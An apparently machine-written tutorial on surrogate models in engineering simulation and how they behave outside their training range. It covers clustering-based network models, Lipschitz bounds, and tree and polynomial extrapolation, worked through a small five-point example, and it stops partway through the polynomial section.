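# Learned surrogate models outside their training range, and probabilistic prediction with Bayesian inference and Markov chain Monte Carlo

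## What a surrogate model is and what lies outside its training range

A surrogate model is a fast approximation of a slow simulation or process, learned from examples of its inputs and outputs. The original is called the simulator. Surrogates are also commonly called emulators, as in the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). Engineers use them to search through more designs than they would have time to simulate, and climate scientists and epidemiologists use them in much the same way. A surrogate can be very accurate for inputs that resemble its examples and badly wrong for others, and its output looks equally precise in both cases.

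Bayesian inference is another way to make predictions. The analyst writes down a model with unknown parameters, works out which parameter values fit the observations, and gets a spread of predictions instead of a single number. A wide spread can be a sign that a prediction is unreliable, provided the model is roughly right.

### Building a surrogate

Surrogate models are useful because simulations can take a long time to run. In the late 1990s NASA simulated a reusable rocket booster that was meant to glide back to Earth. The program took three inputs (speed, angle of attack and side-slip angle) and returned six forces and moments on the booster. According to the textbook chapter *Four Motivating Datasets*, each combination of inputs took between five and twenty hours to run. Roohi (2026), in *Machine learning for rarefied gas transport in vacuum and micro/nano systems*, writes that one three-dimensional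 simulation of a very thin gas can take thousands of processor-hours, and that tasks such as design optimisation may need from a hundred to a hundred thousand runs.

In *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design*, Verrinder and Markham (2026) set out to predict six performance figures of a semiconductor laser from the make-up of its layers. They chose twelve inputs and set a lower and an upper bound for each. The total thickness of the waveguide layers, for instance, could range from 20 to 500 nanometres. These bounds define the training range, the region of inputs that the training examples cover.

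Verrinder and Markham placed the runs inside that region using a Latin hypercube design, which cuts each input's range into as many slices as there are runs and puts one run in each slice. A regular grid is impractical with twelve inputs, since ten values of each would make a trillion combinations. Purely random placement leaves clusters and gaps, as Semenova (2025) notes in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI*. The simulator took about 20 seconds for each of the 5,000 designs. One run crashed, leaving 4,999 examples.

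They then fitted a neural network, a function with thousands of adjustable numbers, to 3,499 of the examples, using another 750 to decide when to stop adjusting. The last 750 they held out for the test. The main score was the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the simulator's output for test design $i$, $\hat y_i$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar y$ is the mean output over the test designs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. The laser surrogate scored above 0.91 on all six figures. It worked through a million designs in about two minutes, where the simulator would have needed 231 days.

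Whether this pays depends on how many predictions the user wants. Roohi gives the break-even number as

$$N^* = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{solve}} - C_{\text{infer}}},$$

the cost of producing the examples and fitting the surrogate, divided by the saving on each later query. For the laser the examples took about 28 hours of computing, the fitting took a minute, and each query saves almost the full 20 seconds. So $N^*$ comes to roughly 5,000, which is just the number of training runs. Someone with 200 designs to check should simply run the simulator.

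Some projects choose their runs as they go. NASA's first booster study used 3,167 runs on grids that researchers refined by hand. *Four Motivating Datasets* reports that a later study, which used a surrogate to choose the next inputs, needed only 780.

### Why a held-out test stops at the edge

If we replaced the finished laser surrogate's predictions for every waveguide thicker than 500 nanometres with random numbers, its $R^2$ on the 750 test designs would not change, because none of them has a waveguide that thick. The same is true of any surrogate tested only within its training range, so a surrogate can score well however wrong its predictions are outside that range.

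D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that a test on randomly held-out examples supports a claim about average performance on future data from the same distribution. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors with equally good held-out scores. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which predictor the user gets.

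How far apart can two equally good models drift? King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, derive a bound. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ agree at a point $X^*$ in the middle of the data, and let their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$. Moving from $X^*$ to a new point $x$ changes each prediction by at most its slope limit times the distance, so

$$\lVert g_1(x) - g_2(x) \rVert \le (L_1 + L_2)\,\lVert x - X^* \rVert .$$

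The maximum possible disagreement between two models grows in proportion to the distance from the training data. Two particular models may disagree much less than this, but the analyst cannot determine from the data whether they do.

In practice, a random split is often an even easier test than this suggests. Roohi points out that neighbouring runs in a dense sweep of inputs are near-duplicates, so a random split mostly tests whether the surrogate can interpolate between runs in its training data. When Roohi's group held out the extreme values of each input instead, the error was routinely several times larger. Materials data have a similar problem, according to *Citrine Informatics* (2026), because chemists tend to measure many small variations on a few successful compounds.

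*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) reports errors for a surrogate that predicts droplet diameter in microfluidic devices. Its mean error was 5.3% on random splits of 868 measurements and 11.3% on 64 measurements from other publications. Some of that gap may come from differences between laboratories and have little to do with how far the inputs lie from the training data. One remedy is to build a separate test set outside the training bounds, as *A Simulation-Driven Digital Workflow Integrating Bayesian Optimization for Early-Stage Process Design* (2026) did for a chemical plant. This requires extra simulator runs and covers only the part of the outside region that those runs reach.

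### Two meanings of extrapolation

Extrapolation is prediction for an input or state outside the training range. The literature draws the boundary of that range in two ways.

One definition of the training range uses the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that could have appeared in training. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses this definition. If $g$ is the true function, $f$ the learned one, $\mathcal{D}$ the support and $\mathcal{P}$ a distribution over inputs outside $\mathcal{D}$, the extrapolation error is $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}[\ell(f(x), g(x))]$, where $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. This error depends on $\mathcal{P}$, so the same surrogate can have a different extrapolation error for each choice of $\mathcal{P}$.

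The other uses the convex hull of the training points, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and the straight line between any two points in the region. With one input, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the training points. Predicting inside the hull counts as interpolation, and predicting outside it counts as extrapolation.

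The two definitions can disagree about whether a point on the board is inside the training range. If we scatter twenty pins at random over a square, the corners belong to the support, since a pin could have landed there, but at least one corner will almost certainly lie outside the band. If we scatter the pins over a ring instead, the centre is well inside the band, but no pin could land there. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) remark in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* that the two definitions are not completely compatible.

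If the pins lie along a diagonal strip, a point in the empty upper-left corner is far outside the band even though its horizontal and vertical coordinates are both ordinary. Checking each input against its own minimum and maximum would miss it. King and Zeng found this in political data when they asked what would have happened if every full democracy had been an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy, with all else unchanged. After this switch, 71.6% of the 5,814 country-years fell outside the hull. The data included autocracies and countries as rich as Canada, but no autocracy that resembled Canada in other respects.

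With many inputs, the hull becomes a poor guide to whether a point is within the training range. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem for points distributed uniformly in a $d$-dimensional ball. With fewer than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, the chance that a new point from the same ball lies in their hull goes to zero as $d$ grows. For $d = 100$, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that in high dimensions nearly all of a solid's volume lies close to its surface, and that points around the rim of a disc each lie outside the hull of the others. Using features from a trained network, Balestriero and colleagues also found that the share of ImageNet test images inside the training hull fell from 90% with ten features to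 1% with thirty.

They conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model will perform. This seems right for image recognition, where networks do well on test images that are nearly all outside the hull. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that nearness to the training examples is a better indicator of accuracy than hull membership. That fits the proposal in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) to treat interpolation and extrapolation as two ends of a continuum. But for a simulator with a few inputs and stated bounds, the simple distinction between inside and outside still works well enough.

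### Inputs, outputs and time

How far a prediction lies outside the training range is easiest to measure from its inputs. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) divides the distance past the largest training value by the width of the training range. If a model is trained on input values from 0 to 4 and queried at 5, the query is 25% beyond the range. The study also tested combinations in which every input is near one of its limits, which are within the training range but have few examples near them.

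An output can fall outside the range of the training outputs even when every input is within its training range. For example, an engineer might search the laser designs for a threshold current lower than any training run produced. Finding such a value is often the purpose of the search, but some surrogates cannot predict one because they only average stored outputs.

Many surrogates advance a simulation step by step, using each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors accumulate until the state no longer resembles any of the training examples. In *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026), a surrogate for the gradual loss of one metal from an alloy had errors below 5% over the training period and up to 15–20% after it. Even 20% was tolerable for that alloy, because two simulator runs with different random seeds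 differed by more. For another composition, the surrogate failed to predict that the whole process slowed down. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) tests interpolation and extrapolation in time separately, leaving out intermediate time steps for interpolation and cutting off the ends of the trajectories for extrapolation.

Even a correct model can predict badly outside the range of the data it was fitted to. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with a standard model in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. They then fitted the same model to the early case numbers. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the data determine only that difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2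 per day, but the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 4.5%. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

### Known inputs, unknown parameters

Modeling the epidemic involves two tasks that are easy to confuse. One is predicting an output from known inputs. The other is parameter inference, which means estimating a model's unknown parameters from observations. *Simulation Experiment Design for Calibration via Active Learning* (2024) writes the simulator as $\eta(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the inputs that an experimenter sets and $\theta$ is the parameters that nobody can observe directly.

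*Four Motivating Datasets* describes an experiment in which a laser pulse strikes a beryllium disk and drives a shock wave down a tube of xenon. The researchers wanted to predict how far the shock would travel in a given time. Their simulator also required two inputs that no one could set in the laboratory, one of them a scale factor for the laser energy that reaches the shock. They had measurements from twenty laser shots, all with round tubes, and hoped to predict the result for oval tubes. One of their two simulation campaigns included oval tubes, so the prediction lies outside the range of the measurements but inside that of the simulations. Its accuracy therefore depends on how well the simulator models oval tubes.

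Bayesian inference handles the unknown scale factor with four ingredients.

The prior is the probability distribution that the analyst assigns to the unknown parameters before using the data. The first simulation campaign varied the scale factor between 0.40 and 1.10, and an analyst with no preference within those limits could spread the probability evenly between them. Values outside the limits would then have zero probability, and no shot data could change that.

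The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for a given value of the parameters, $p(\text{data} \mid \theta)$. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, an observation $y_i$ at inputs $x_i$ contributes a factor proportional to $\exp\!\left(-(y_i - \eta(x_i,\theta))^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)$. A prediction that misses by one standard deviation gives a factor of 0.61, and one that misses by three gives 0.011.

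The posterior is the probability distribution of the parameters after the analyst has used the data. Bayes' rule makes it proportional to prior times likelihood:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\text{data})}.$$

Suppose the scale factor could only be 0.6 or 0.9, with equal prior probability, and the result of a single shot differs from the simulator's prediction by one standard deviation if the factor is 0.6 and by three if it is 0.9. The posterior probabilities are then 98% for 0.6 and 2% for 0.9.

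The predictive distribution is the distribution of a future outcome. In Bayesian inference the analyst gets it by averaging the model's predictions over the posterior,

$$p(y_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{new}}, \text{data}) = \int p(y_{\text{new}} \mid x_{\text{new}}, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \text{data})\, d\theta .$$

The posterior predictive distribution spreads out where parameter values that remain plausible give different predictions, as they do at the peaks of the two epidemics. The integral that defines it seldom has an exact solution, so analysts usually approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). This family of algorithms draws samples from the posterior by a guided random walk. Every prediction in the average still comes from the one model the analyst chose. King and Zeng show a straight line and a quadratic that fit the same data equally well, but far from the data the quadratic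 falls outside the straight line's confidence interval.

### Five measurements

A small data set is enough to compare the methods. Someone measures a quantity $y$ at five values of $x$ and states that each measurement error has standard deviation 1.

| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| measured $y$ | 0 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

With an error of that size, any of these values could easily be off by 1. In fact, all five points lie exactly on the true curve, $y = x + 0.1x^2$, but the person fitting a model knows only the table and the stated error.

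The task is to predict $y$ at $x = 10$, which lies beyond the upper end of the training range by one and a half times the range's width. The true value is $10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 20$, more than three times the largest measurement.

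## Clustering-based surrogates and why they stay within their data

A simple surrogate for the five measurements sorts them into groups and predicts the average of the group nearest the query. The usual sorting algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, or clusters, and gives each a starting centre. The algorithm assigns every example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats both steps until no example changes cluster. The final centres are called centroids.

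Suppose we ask for two clusters and start the centres at $x = 0$ and $x = 3$. The points 0 and 1 go to the first centre, and 2, 3 and 4 go to the second. The centres then move to 0.5 and 3, after which no point changes cluster and the algorithm stops. The measured values average 0.55 in the lower cluster and

$$\frac{2.4 + 3.9 + 5.6}{3} = 3.97$$

in the upper one.

For any query beyond $x = 4$, the upper centroid is the nearest, so the surrogate returns 3.97. At $x = 10$ the true value is 20. The surrogate also returns 3.97 at $x = 3$, where it is almost exactly right, so the output alone does not show which prediction is wrong. Other starting centres can produce the clusters {0, 1, 2} and {3, 4}, which fit the $x$ values equally well, and the prediction at $x = 10$ is then 4.75. Even a separate cluster for every point only raises the prediction to 5.6, the largest measurement. A user who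 wants a warning has to add one, for instance by checking the distance to the nearest centroid, which is 7 units for $x = 10$ and at most 1 unit for every training point.

Clustering-based surrogates are a poor choice for a steadily rising curve. They work much better on systems that keep returning to similar states, as many fluid flows do.

### The cluster-based network model

*Cluster-based network model* (Li, Fernex and colleagues, 2020) applies clustering to a mixing layer, the zone where a fast stream of fluid slides past a slow one. The boundary between the streams rolls up into vortices, which drift downstream and sometimes merge in pairs. The data are 10,000 snapshots from a conventional flow simulation, each recording the velocity at every grid point at one moment.

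The k-means algorithm treats each snapshot as a single point in a space with one dimension per velocity value, and sorts these points into ten clusters. If cluster $\mathcal{C}_k$ contains $M_k$ snapshots $u^m$, its centroid is the average flow

$$c_k = \frac{1}{M_k} \sum_{u^m \in \mathcal{C}_k} u^m .$$

Six of the ten centroids show vortices drifting downstream, and the other four show a pair merging.

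The snapshots come in order of time, so replacing each one by the number of its cluster turns the simulation into a sequence such as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. The model ignores the repeats and counts the moves. If the flow moves from cluster $j$ to cluster $i$ on $n_{ij}$ occasions and leaves cluster $j$ on $n_j$ occasions in all, the probability that $i$ comes next is

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_j} .$$

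Suppose the flow leaves cluster 2 forty times, going to cluster 3 thirty times and to cluster 8 ten times. Then $Q_{32} = 0.75$ and $Q_{82} = 0.25$.

The model also needs a duration for each move between clusters. For a single move, Li and colleagues add half the time the flow spends in the old cluster to half the time it spends in the new one. The transition time $T_{ij}$ is the average of this sum over all moves from $j$ to $i$.

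To make a prediction, the model starts at a centroid $c_j$, draws the next centroid $c_i$ at random with the probabilities in $Q$, and moves towards it in a straight line at constant speed. If it leaves at time $t_0$, its state on the way is

$$\hat u(t) = \alpha\, c_j + (1 - \alpha)\, c_i, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{t - t_0}{T_{ij}} .$$

Each time the model reaches a cluster, it draws the next one at random. It does not use the equations of fluid motion, but the model of the mixing layer reproduced the size and timing of the main oscillations over 100 time units, or about ten periods.

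The method developed from the cluster-based Markov model in *Cluster-based reduced-order modelling of a mixing layer* (Kaiser, Noack and colleagues, 2013). The Markov model uses the same kind of centroids but advances in fixed time steps and predicts the probability of being in each cluster instead of a single path. If the vector $p^l$ holds these probabilities after $l$ steps, and $P_{ij}$ is the probability of going from cluster $j$ to cluster $i$ in one step, then $p^{l+1} = P\,p^l$.

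Li and colleagues show the drawback with a point that circles at constant speed through four clusters, taking sixteen steps per revolution. The point always leaves a cluster at the fourth step. The Markov model's probabilities come from counting steps, which gives the point a 3/4 chance of staying at each step and a $(3/4)^4$, or 32%, chance of not having left after four. After about one revolution, the model gives the four clusters almost equal probabilities and no longer predicts where the point is. The network model avoids this because it stores the transition time, a quarter of a revolution, directly.

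The Markov model is more accurate than the network model for long-run averages. Li and colleagues compared them on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solution circles one wing of a butterfly shape for a while and then switches unpredictably to the other. The Markov model predicted the share of time the system spends in each cluster to within 0.5%, and the network model to within about 10%.

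Kaiser and colleagues explain that the Markov model's probabilities spread because of the size of the clusters and the length of the time step. All of the probability remains on clusters found in the data, so the spread cannot indicate that the real flow has gone somewhere else.

### Why every prediction lies between the snapshots

A network model that moves in straight lines between centroids never leaves the convex hull of its snapshots, which is the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The centroid of cluster $k$ is such an average, with weight $1/M_k$ on each snapshot in the cluster and zero on the rest. A predicted state between $c_j$ and $c_i$ is $\alpha c_j + (1-\alpha) c_i$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so each snapshot in cluster $j$ has weight $\alpha/M_j$ and each snapshot in cluster $i$ has weight $(1-\alpha)/M_i$. These weights are nonnegative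 and sum to $\alpha + (1 - \alpha) = 1$, so the state is in the hull.

This also limits how large an oscillation the model can predict. Let $\bar u$ be the mean flow and $w_m$ the weights of the snapshots in a predicted state $\hat u$. Then

$$\lVert \hat u - \bar u \rVert = \Big\lVert \sum_m w_m (u^m - \bar u) \Big\rVert \le \sum_m w_m \lVert u^m - \bar u \rVert \le \max_m \lVert u^m - \bar u \rVert .$$

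The left-hand side is the size of the predicted fluctuation, and the right-hand side is the size of the largest fluctuation in the data. If the real flow later develops a fluctuation larger than that, the model cannot reproduce it.

The predictions usually fall short of even the observed maximum, because averaging shrinks them. If the circling point stays at distance 1 from the centre, averaging over a quarter of the circle puts each centroid at distance 0.90. Halfway between two neighbouring centroids, the model is only 0.64 from the centre. The network model of the mixing layer also had a lower overall fluctuation level than the simulation, because averaging had removed the variation within each cluster.

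Using more clusters reduces this loss but leaves fewer observed moves for estimating each entry of $Q$. When Li and colleagues compared models with 10, 20, 50 and 100 clusters, the one with 10 had the smallest error for predictions between 12.5 and 50 time units ahead.

The proof depends on joining the centroids with straight lines. Li and colleagues plotted their trajectories with smooth curves instead, which can bulge slightly outside the hull. The bulge comes from the smoothing and carries no information about larger oscillations.

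A state inside the hull can also be unrealistic. When the Markov model of the circling point reaches equal probabilities for all clusters, the average of its centroids is the centre of the circle, where the point never goes.

Li and colleagues say they deliberately confined the model to its data, giving up extrapolation for robustness. A common alternative describes the flow as its mean plus a sum of fixed patterns, and uses equations to calculate each pattern's strength over time. These strengths have no built-in limit, so the model can describe states far from its data, but it can also be badly wrong there. For the mixing layer, such models have produced transients that were orders of magnitude too large. The network model can run for any length of time without diverging.

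Keeping predictions near the training data works well for a flow that has settled into a recurring pattern. If the real flow leaves that region, however, the predictions still look plausible, so the error is harder to spot than if they had blown up.

Later versions reproduce more of the observed range but do not go beyond it. In *Cluster-based network modeling*, Fernex, Noack and Semaan (2020) let the next cluster depend on the last $L$ clusters instead of just the current one. With 50 clusters and $L = 22$, their model captured the growing oscillations on each wing of the Lorenz system, which the ten-cluster model of Li and colleagues could not resolve. It also reproduced rare bursts of energy dissipation in a two-dimensional flow, generating 62 where the data had 58. But it assembles these bursts from averages of recorded states, so it cannot produce a burst larger than any on record. Fernex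 and colleagues list this inability to predict higher amplitudes as a drawback of the method.

Hou, Deng and Noack (*Dynamics-augmented cluster-based network model*, 2023) divide each cluster further by averaging over separate stretches of the trajectory. This distinguishes large oscillations from small ones more finely. The new centroids are still averages of snapshots, so they also lie inside the convex hull of the snapshots.

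### Grouping the points of a material

Engineers who study composite materials want to know how a small block of, say, woven fibres deforms under load, but simulating every point of the weave takes too long. *Self-consistent clustering analysis* (Liu, Bessa and Liu, 2016) describes a method that groups points of the material instead of snapshots in time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-consistent clustering analysis for homogenisation of heterogeneous plates*, adapt the method to thin plates. They first simulate six simple loads under which the material behaves elastically, meaning that it would spring back if the load were removed. For each point $x$ they record the tensor $\mathbb{O}(x)$ that relates the local strain to the average strain of the whole block,

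$$\varepsilon(x) = \mathbb{O}(x) : \bar\varepsilon ,$$

and k-means puts points with similar $\mathbb{O}(x)$ into one cluster. They then treat the strain as uniform within each cluster. One of their perforated plates has a grid of 320 by 320 points, so the full simulation must find the strain at up to 102,400 places, while the reduced one needs a single strain per cluster.

This method still solves the equilibrium equations for whatever load the user applies, so the resulting strains can exceed any in the six initial simulations, and the convex-hull argument does not apply. Only the grouping of points stays fixed, on the assumption described in the 2025 study as "similar responses once, similar responses always." Two points that stretch alike under a light load stay in the same cluster even if a heavier load cracks only one of them.

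This did little harm in the plate tests, where the reduced model matched the full simulation with less than a tenth of the computation, including for a woven composite with damage. However, according to the study, errors from the initial grouping can accumulate once the material stops behaving elastically.

Fracture is harder because the damage concentrates in narrow zones that the original clusters may not follow. For the related problem of softening materials, *Adaptive Spatiotemporal Dimension Reduction in Concurrent Multiscale Damage Analysis* (2022) replaces a grouping by position, fixed in advance, with one that can change. Ferreira, Andrade Pires and Bessa (2022), in *Adaptivity for clustering-based reduced-order modeling of localized history-dependent phenomena*, also update the clusters during the simulation and report better predictions for plasticity, damage and fracture. According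 to Liu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An implicit self-consistent clustering analysis with total formulation for heterogeneous materials*, the traditional method can have trouble converging at all when it simulates damage and failure, though the user can at least see this problem.

### Predicting at a new operating condition

The network model has a fixed ingredient of its own. Its $Q$ and $T$ come from moves counted at one operating condition, which is to say one setting of a control parameter such as the speed of the flow, and they describe only that condition. The Lorenz system shows how much a different setting can matter. Its equations are

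$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(r - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3} z ,$$

where the control parameter $r$ represents the strength of the heating that drives the motion. Between $r = 30$ and $r = 70$ the variance of each coordinate grows 2.5-fold and the main oscillation almost doubles in frequency. A network model built at 30 would therefore circle too narrowly and too slowly at 70.

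Fernex and colleagues proposed a simple extension that averages the transitions of nearby centroids from the two closest observed conditions. They tested it on the Lorenz system at $r = 28$, using data from $r = 26$ and $r = 30$. Olivucci, Rival and Semaan (2026), in *Control-oriented cluster-based reduced-order modelling*, go further with CNMc, a method that learns how the whole network changes with the control parameter.

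The method begins by aligning the data from the different conditions, since clusters that fit the small orbits at $r = 30$ would not fit the large ones at 70. For each condition it subtracts the mean state $\bar u$, multiplies by a factor $\gamma$ that standardises the spread, and applies a rotation $R$ that lines up the main directions with those of a reference condition:

$$u' = \gamma R\,(u - \bar u) .$$

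In these shared coordinates the trajectories roughly overlap, so one set of clusters works for all of them. CNMc computes a separate $Q$ and $T$ for each condition and fits regressions for $Q$, $T$, $\bar u$, $\gamma$ and $R$ as functions of the control parameter. For a new condition, it predicts these quantities from the regressions, rescales $Q$ so that the probabilities leaving each cluster add up to one, generates a trajectory in the shared coordinates and reverses the alignment.

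CNMc can leave the hull of the original snapshots because it reverses the alignment. If the regression predicts a wider spread at the new condition, the method stretches the centroids to match, possibly beyond the training data. Whether they end up in the right place depends on the regressions. For the Lorenz system, Olivucci and colleagues used piecewise linear functions for the alignment and cubic polynomials for $Q$ and $T$, so these curves, rather than the clusters, have to extrapolate.

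Olivucci and colleagues trained their model on $r = 30$, 40, 60 and 70 and withheld $r = 50$ for the main test. This tests interpolation, because 50 is in the middle of the training range, although they describe the task as out-of-distribution generalisation.

They scored it on the share of time in each cluster, the frequency spectrum and the autocorrelation $\rho(\tau)$, which measures how strongly the state at one moment resembles the state a time $\tau$ later. The error of a predicted autocorrelation $\hat\rho$ is

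$$\frac{\int |\rho(\tau) - \hat\rho(\tau)|\, d\tau}{\int |\rho(\tau)|\, d\tau} .$$

With 14 clusters and a memory of $L = 10$, CNMc had an autocorrelation error of 0.20 relative to an ordinary network model trained directly on data from $r = 50$. Relative to the simulation, the network model's error was 0.42 and CNMc's was 0.57.

CNMc also did well on a turbulent flow over a wall with travelling ripples. After training on five combinations of ripple period and height, it predicted the flow for a sixth with only a slight lag.

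Olivucci and colleagues then withheld each of the five Lorenz conditions in turn. They shortened the memory to $L = 2$ for these runs because a longer memory makes the data very sparse. With 14 clusters and $L = 10$, the table of transition probabilities has $14^{11}$ entries, or about four trillion, but each simulation had only 500,000 time steps. All errors below are relative to an ordinary network model trained on the withheld condition.

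| Withheld $r$ | Type of prediction | Autocorrelation error | Frequency spectrum error | Error in share of time per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | extrapolation | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 40 | interpolation | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50 | interpolation | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 60 | interpolation | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 70 | extrapolation | 1.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The autocorrelation error is two to three times larger for the withheld conditions at the edges, 30 and 70, than for those in between. Each edge condition has training data on only one side and lies outside the remaining training range by a third of that range's width. Distance to the nearest training condition does not explain the larger error, because it is 10 units for every withheld condition.

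At $r = 70$, CNMc's autocorrelation error of 1.01 was no better than that of a model that predicted zero autocorrelation at every delay, which would score exactly 1. CNMc still predicted the share of time in each cluster fairly well. It may have got the approximate shape of the motion right and the timing wrong, since even a small error in the frequency puts two oscillations out of step after enough cycles. These results come from single runs of one small system, and other settings might reduce the errors at the edges.

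CNMc cannot capture some changes, however well its curves extrapolate. It fits a regression only to entries of $Q$ that are above zero in at least one training condition, so a transition that first occurs at the new condition keeps a probability of zero. The motion may also stop. At $r = 20$, the Lorenz system eventually comes to rest at one of two points. A network model always moves to another centroid, so CNMc would keep oscillating at $r = 20$ unless its fitted scale happened to shrink the whole pattern to a point.

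## What trees, polynomials, Gaussian processes and neural networks predict beyond their data

Clustering-based surrogates stay inside their data by design. Most other surrogates have no such limit, so at $x = 10$ in the five-point example they could in principle predict anything. Their predictions there depend on an assumption built into each method, which many users never choose deliberately.

### What the data alone can guarantee

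Without an assumption about the simulator, the data put no limit on the error. A smooth curve can pass through all five measurements and still take any value at $x = 10$.

The simplest useful assumption is a speed limit. Suppose the simulator's output $f$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Mathematicians call the smallest such $L$ the Lipschitz constant. An example at $x_i$ then confines the output at a new input $w$ to within $L\,d(x_i, w)$ of $f(x_i)$, where $d$ is the distance. Regier and Stark (2013), in *Mini-Minimax Uncertainty Quantification for Emulators*, combine these limits over all the examples into a highest and a lowest possible value,

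$$e^+(w) = \min_i \left[f(x_i) + L\,d(x_i, w)\right], \qquad e^-(w) = \max_i \left[f(x_i) - L\,d(x_i, w)\right].$$

The curves $e^+$ and $e^-$ both fit the data and stay within the limit on how fast the function can change, so either could be the true function. Predicting halfway between them minimizes the worst-case error, which is half the gap.

We treat the five measurements as exact. Between 0 and 10 the true curve is steepest at $x = 10$, where its slope is 3, so we can take $L = 3$. The last measurement, 5.6 at $x = 4$, then limits the output at $x = 10$ to $5.6 \pm 18$, and the other four don't narrow this range. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error is 5.6, and that error grows by 3 for every unit past $x = 4$.

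In practice nobody knows $L$. The steepest slope in the data is a lower bound on it. Here that slope is 1.7, between the last two points, and using it as $L$ would put the upper limit at $5.6 + 1.7 \times 6 = 15.8$, which excludes the true value of 20. Regier and Stark found a larger gap in a standard test formula for water flowing through a borehole. Its true Lipschitz constant is at least 944, but there was no slope above 367 among 1,000 runs in a Latin hypercube design.

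They also applied the bound to 1,154 runs of a climate model with 21 uncertain parameters, each run taking several days on a supercomputer. Even with the steepest observed slope as $L$, the best possible surrogate could be wrong by 20.95 at one corner of the parameter box, for an output of around 233. Using the output of a single run at the centre of the box as the prediction everywhere would have guaranteed an error of at most 17.34. The box has about two million corners, so 1,154 runs leave nearly all of them unsampled.

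These are worst cases, and the errors for the real climate model may be much smaller. A standard surrogate fitted to 110 of the runs missed the others by 1.03 on average and by 6.73 at most. But those test runs were also far from most of the corners, so they provide little evidence about the error there. Regier and Stark also checked a surrogate at 100,000 random points in an artificial example that also had 21 inputs. The largest error they found was 0.23, but the error was 0.38 at a point the sample had missed. In that example, the halfway prediction can never be off by more than 0.25.

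Stronger assumptions give tighter bounds. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) reviews Pfister and Bühlmann's assumption that derivatives of a chosen order stay within the same limits outside the training range as inside it. Suppose we know the true curve perfectly from 0 to 4, where its slope rises from 1 to 1.8. Assuming that the slope stays within those limits puts the value at $x = 10$ between 11.6 and 16.4, which excludes the true value. The second derivative is 0.2 throughout the training range, and assuming that it stays at 0.2 gives a value of exactly 20. The prediction therefore depends on which derivative the analyst chooses to bound, and even perfect knowledge of the curve between 0 and 4 cannot settle that choice.

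The common surrogates make choices of this kind implicitly. These are their answers for the five points:

| Surrogate | Prediction at $x = 10$ (true value 20) | Further out |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 5.6 | stays at 5.6 |
| Straight lines between points | 15.8 | keeps rising at 1.7 per unit |
| Degree-4 polynomial | 20, with a standard deviation of 1,336 | errors grow with the fourth power of distance |
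| Gaussian process (zero mean, length scale 2) | 0.09, with a standard deviation of 5 | returns to 0 |

### Trees hold their last value

A regression tree splits the input range at thresholds into pieces called leaves, and predicts the average training output in each leaf. If every measurement has its own leaf, the last threshold is at 3.5, and the tree predicts 5.6 for every input above it.

A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. Some resamples leave out the measurement at $x = 4$, and the trees grown on them predict 3.9 or less at $x = 10$. With five points and fully grown trees, the forest's prediction there is about 4.9, which is slightly worse than the single tree's.

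The tree's flat line is also the safest prediction when we know only a speed limit, since the function may then fall after $x = 4$ as easily as it rises. A tree is still a poor choice here because it doesn't use the rising trend we can see. It also gives no indication that its prediction of 5.6 could be off by 18.

### Polynomials multiply their errors

Exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through five given points. Its value at $x = 10$ is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights

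$$w_i = \prod_{j \ne i} \frac{10 - x_j}{x_i - x_j} .$$

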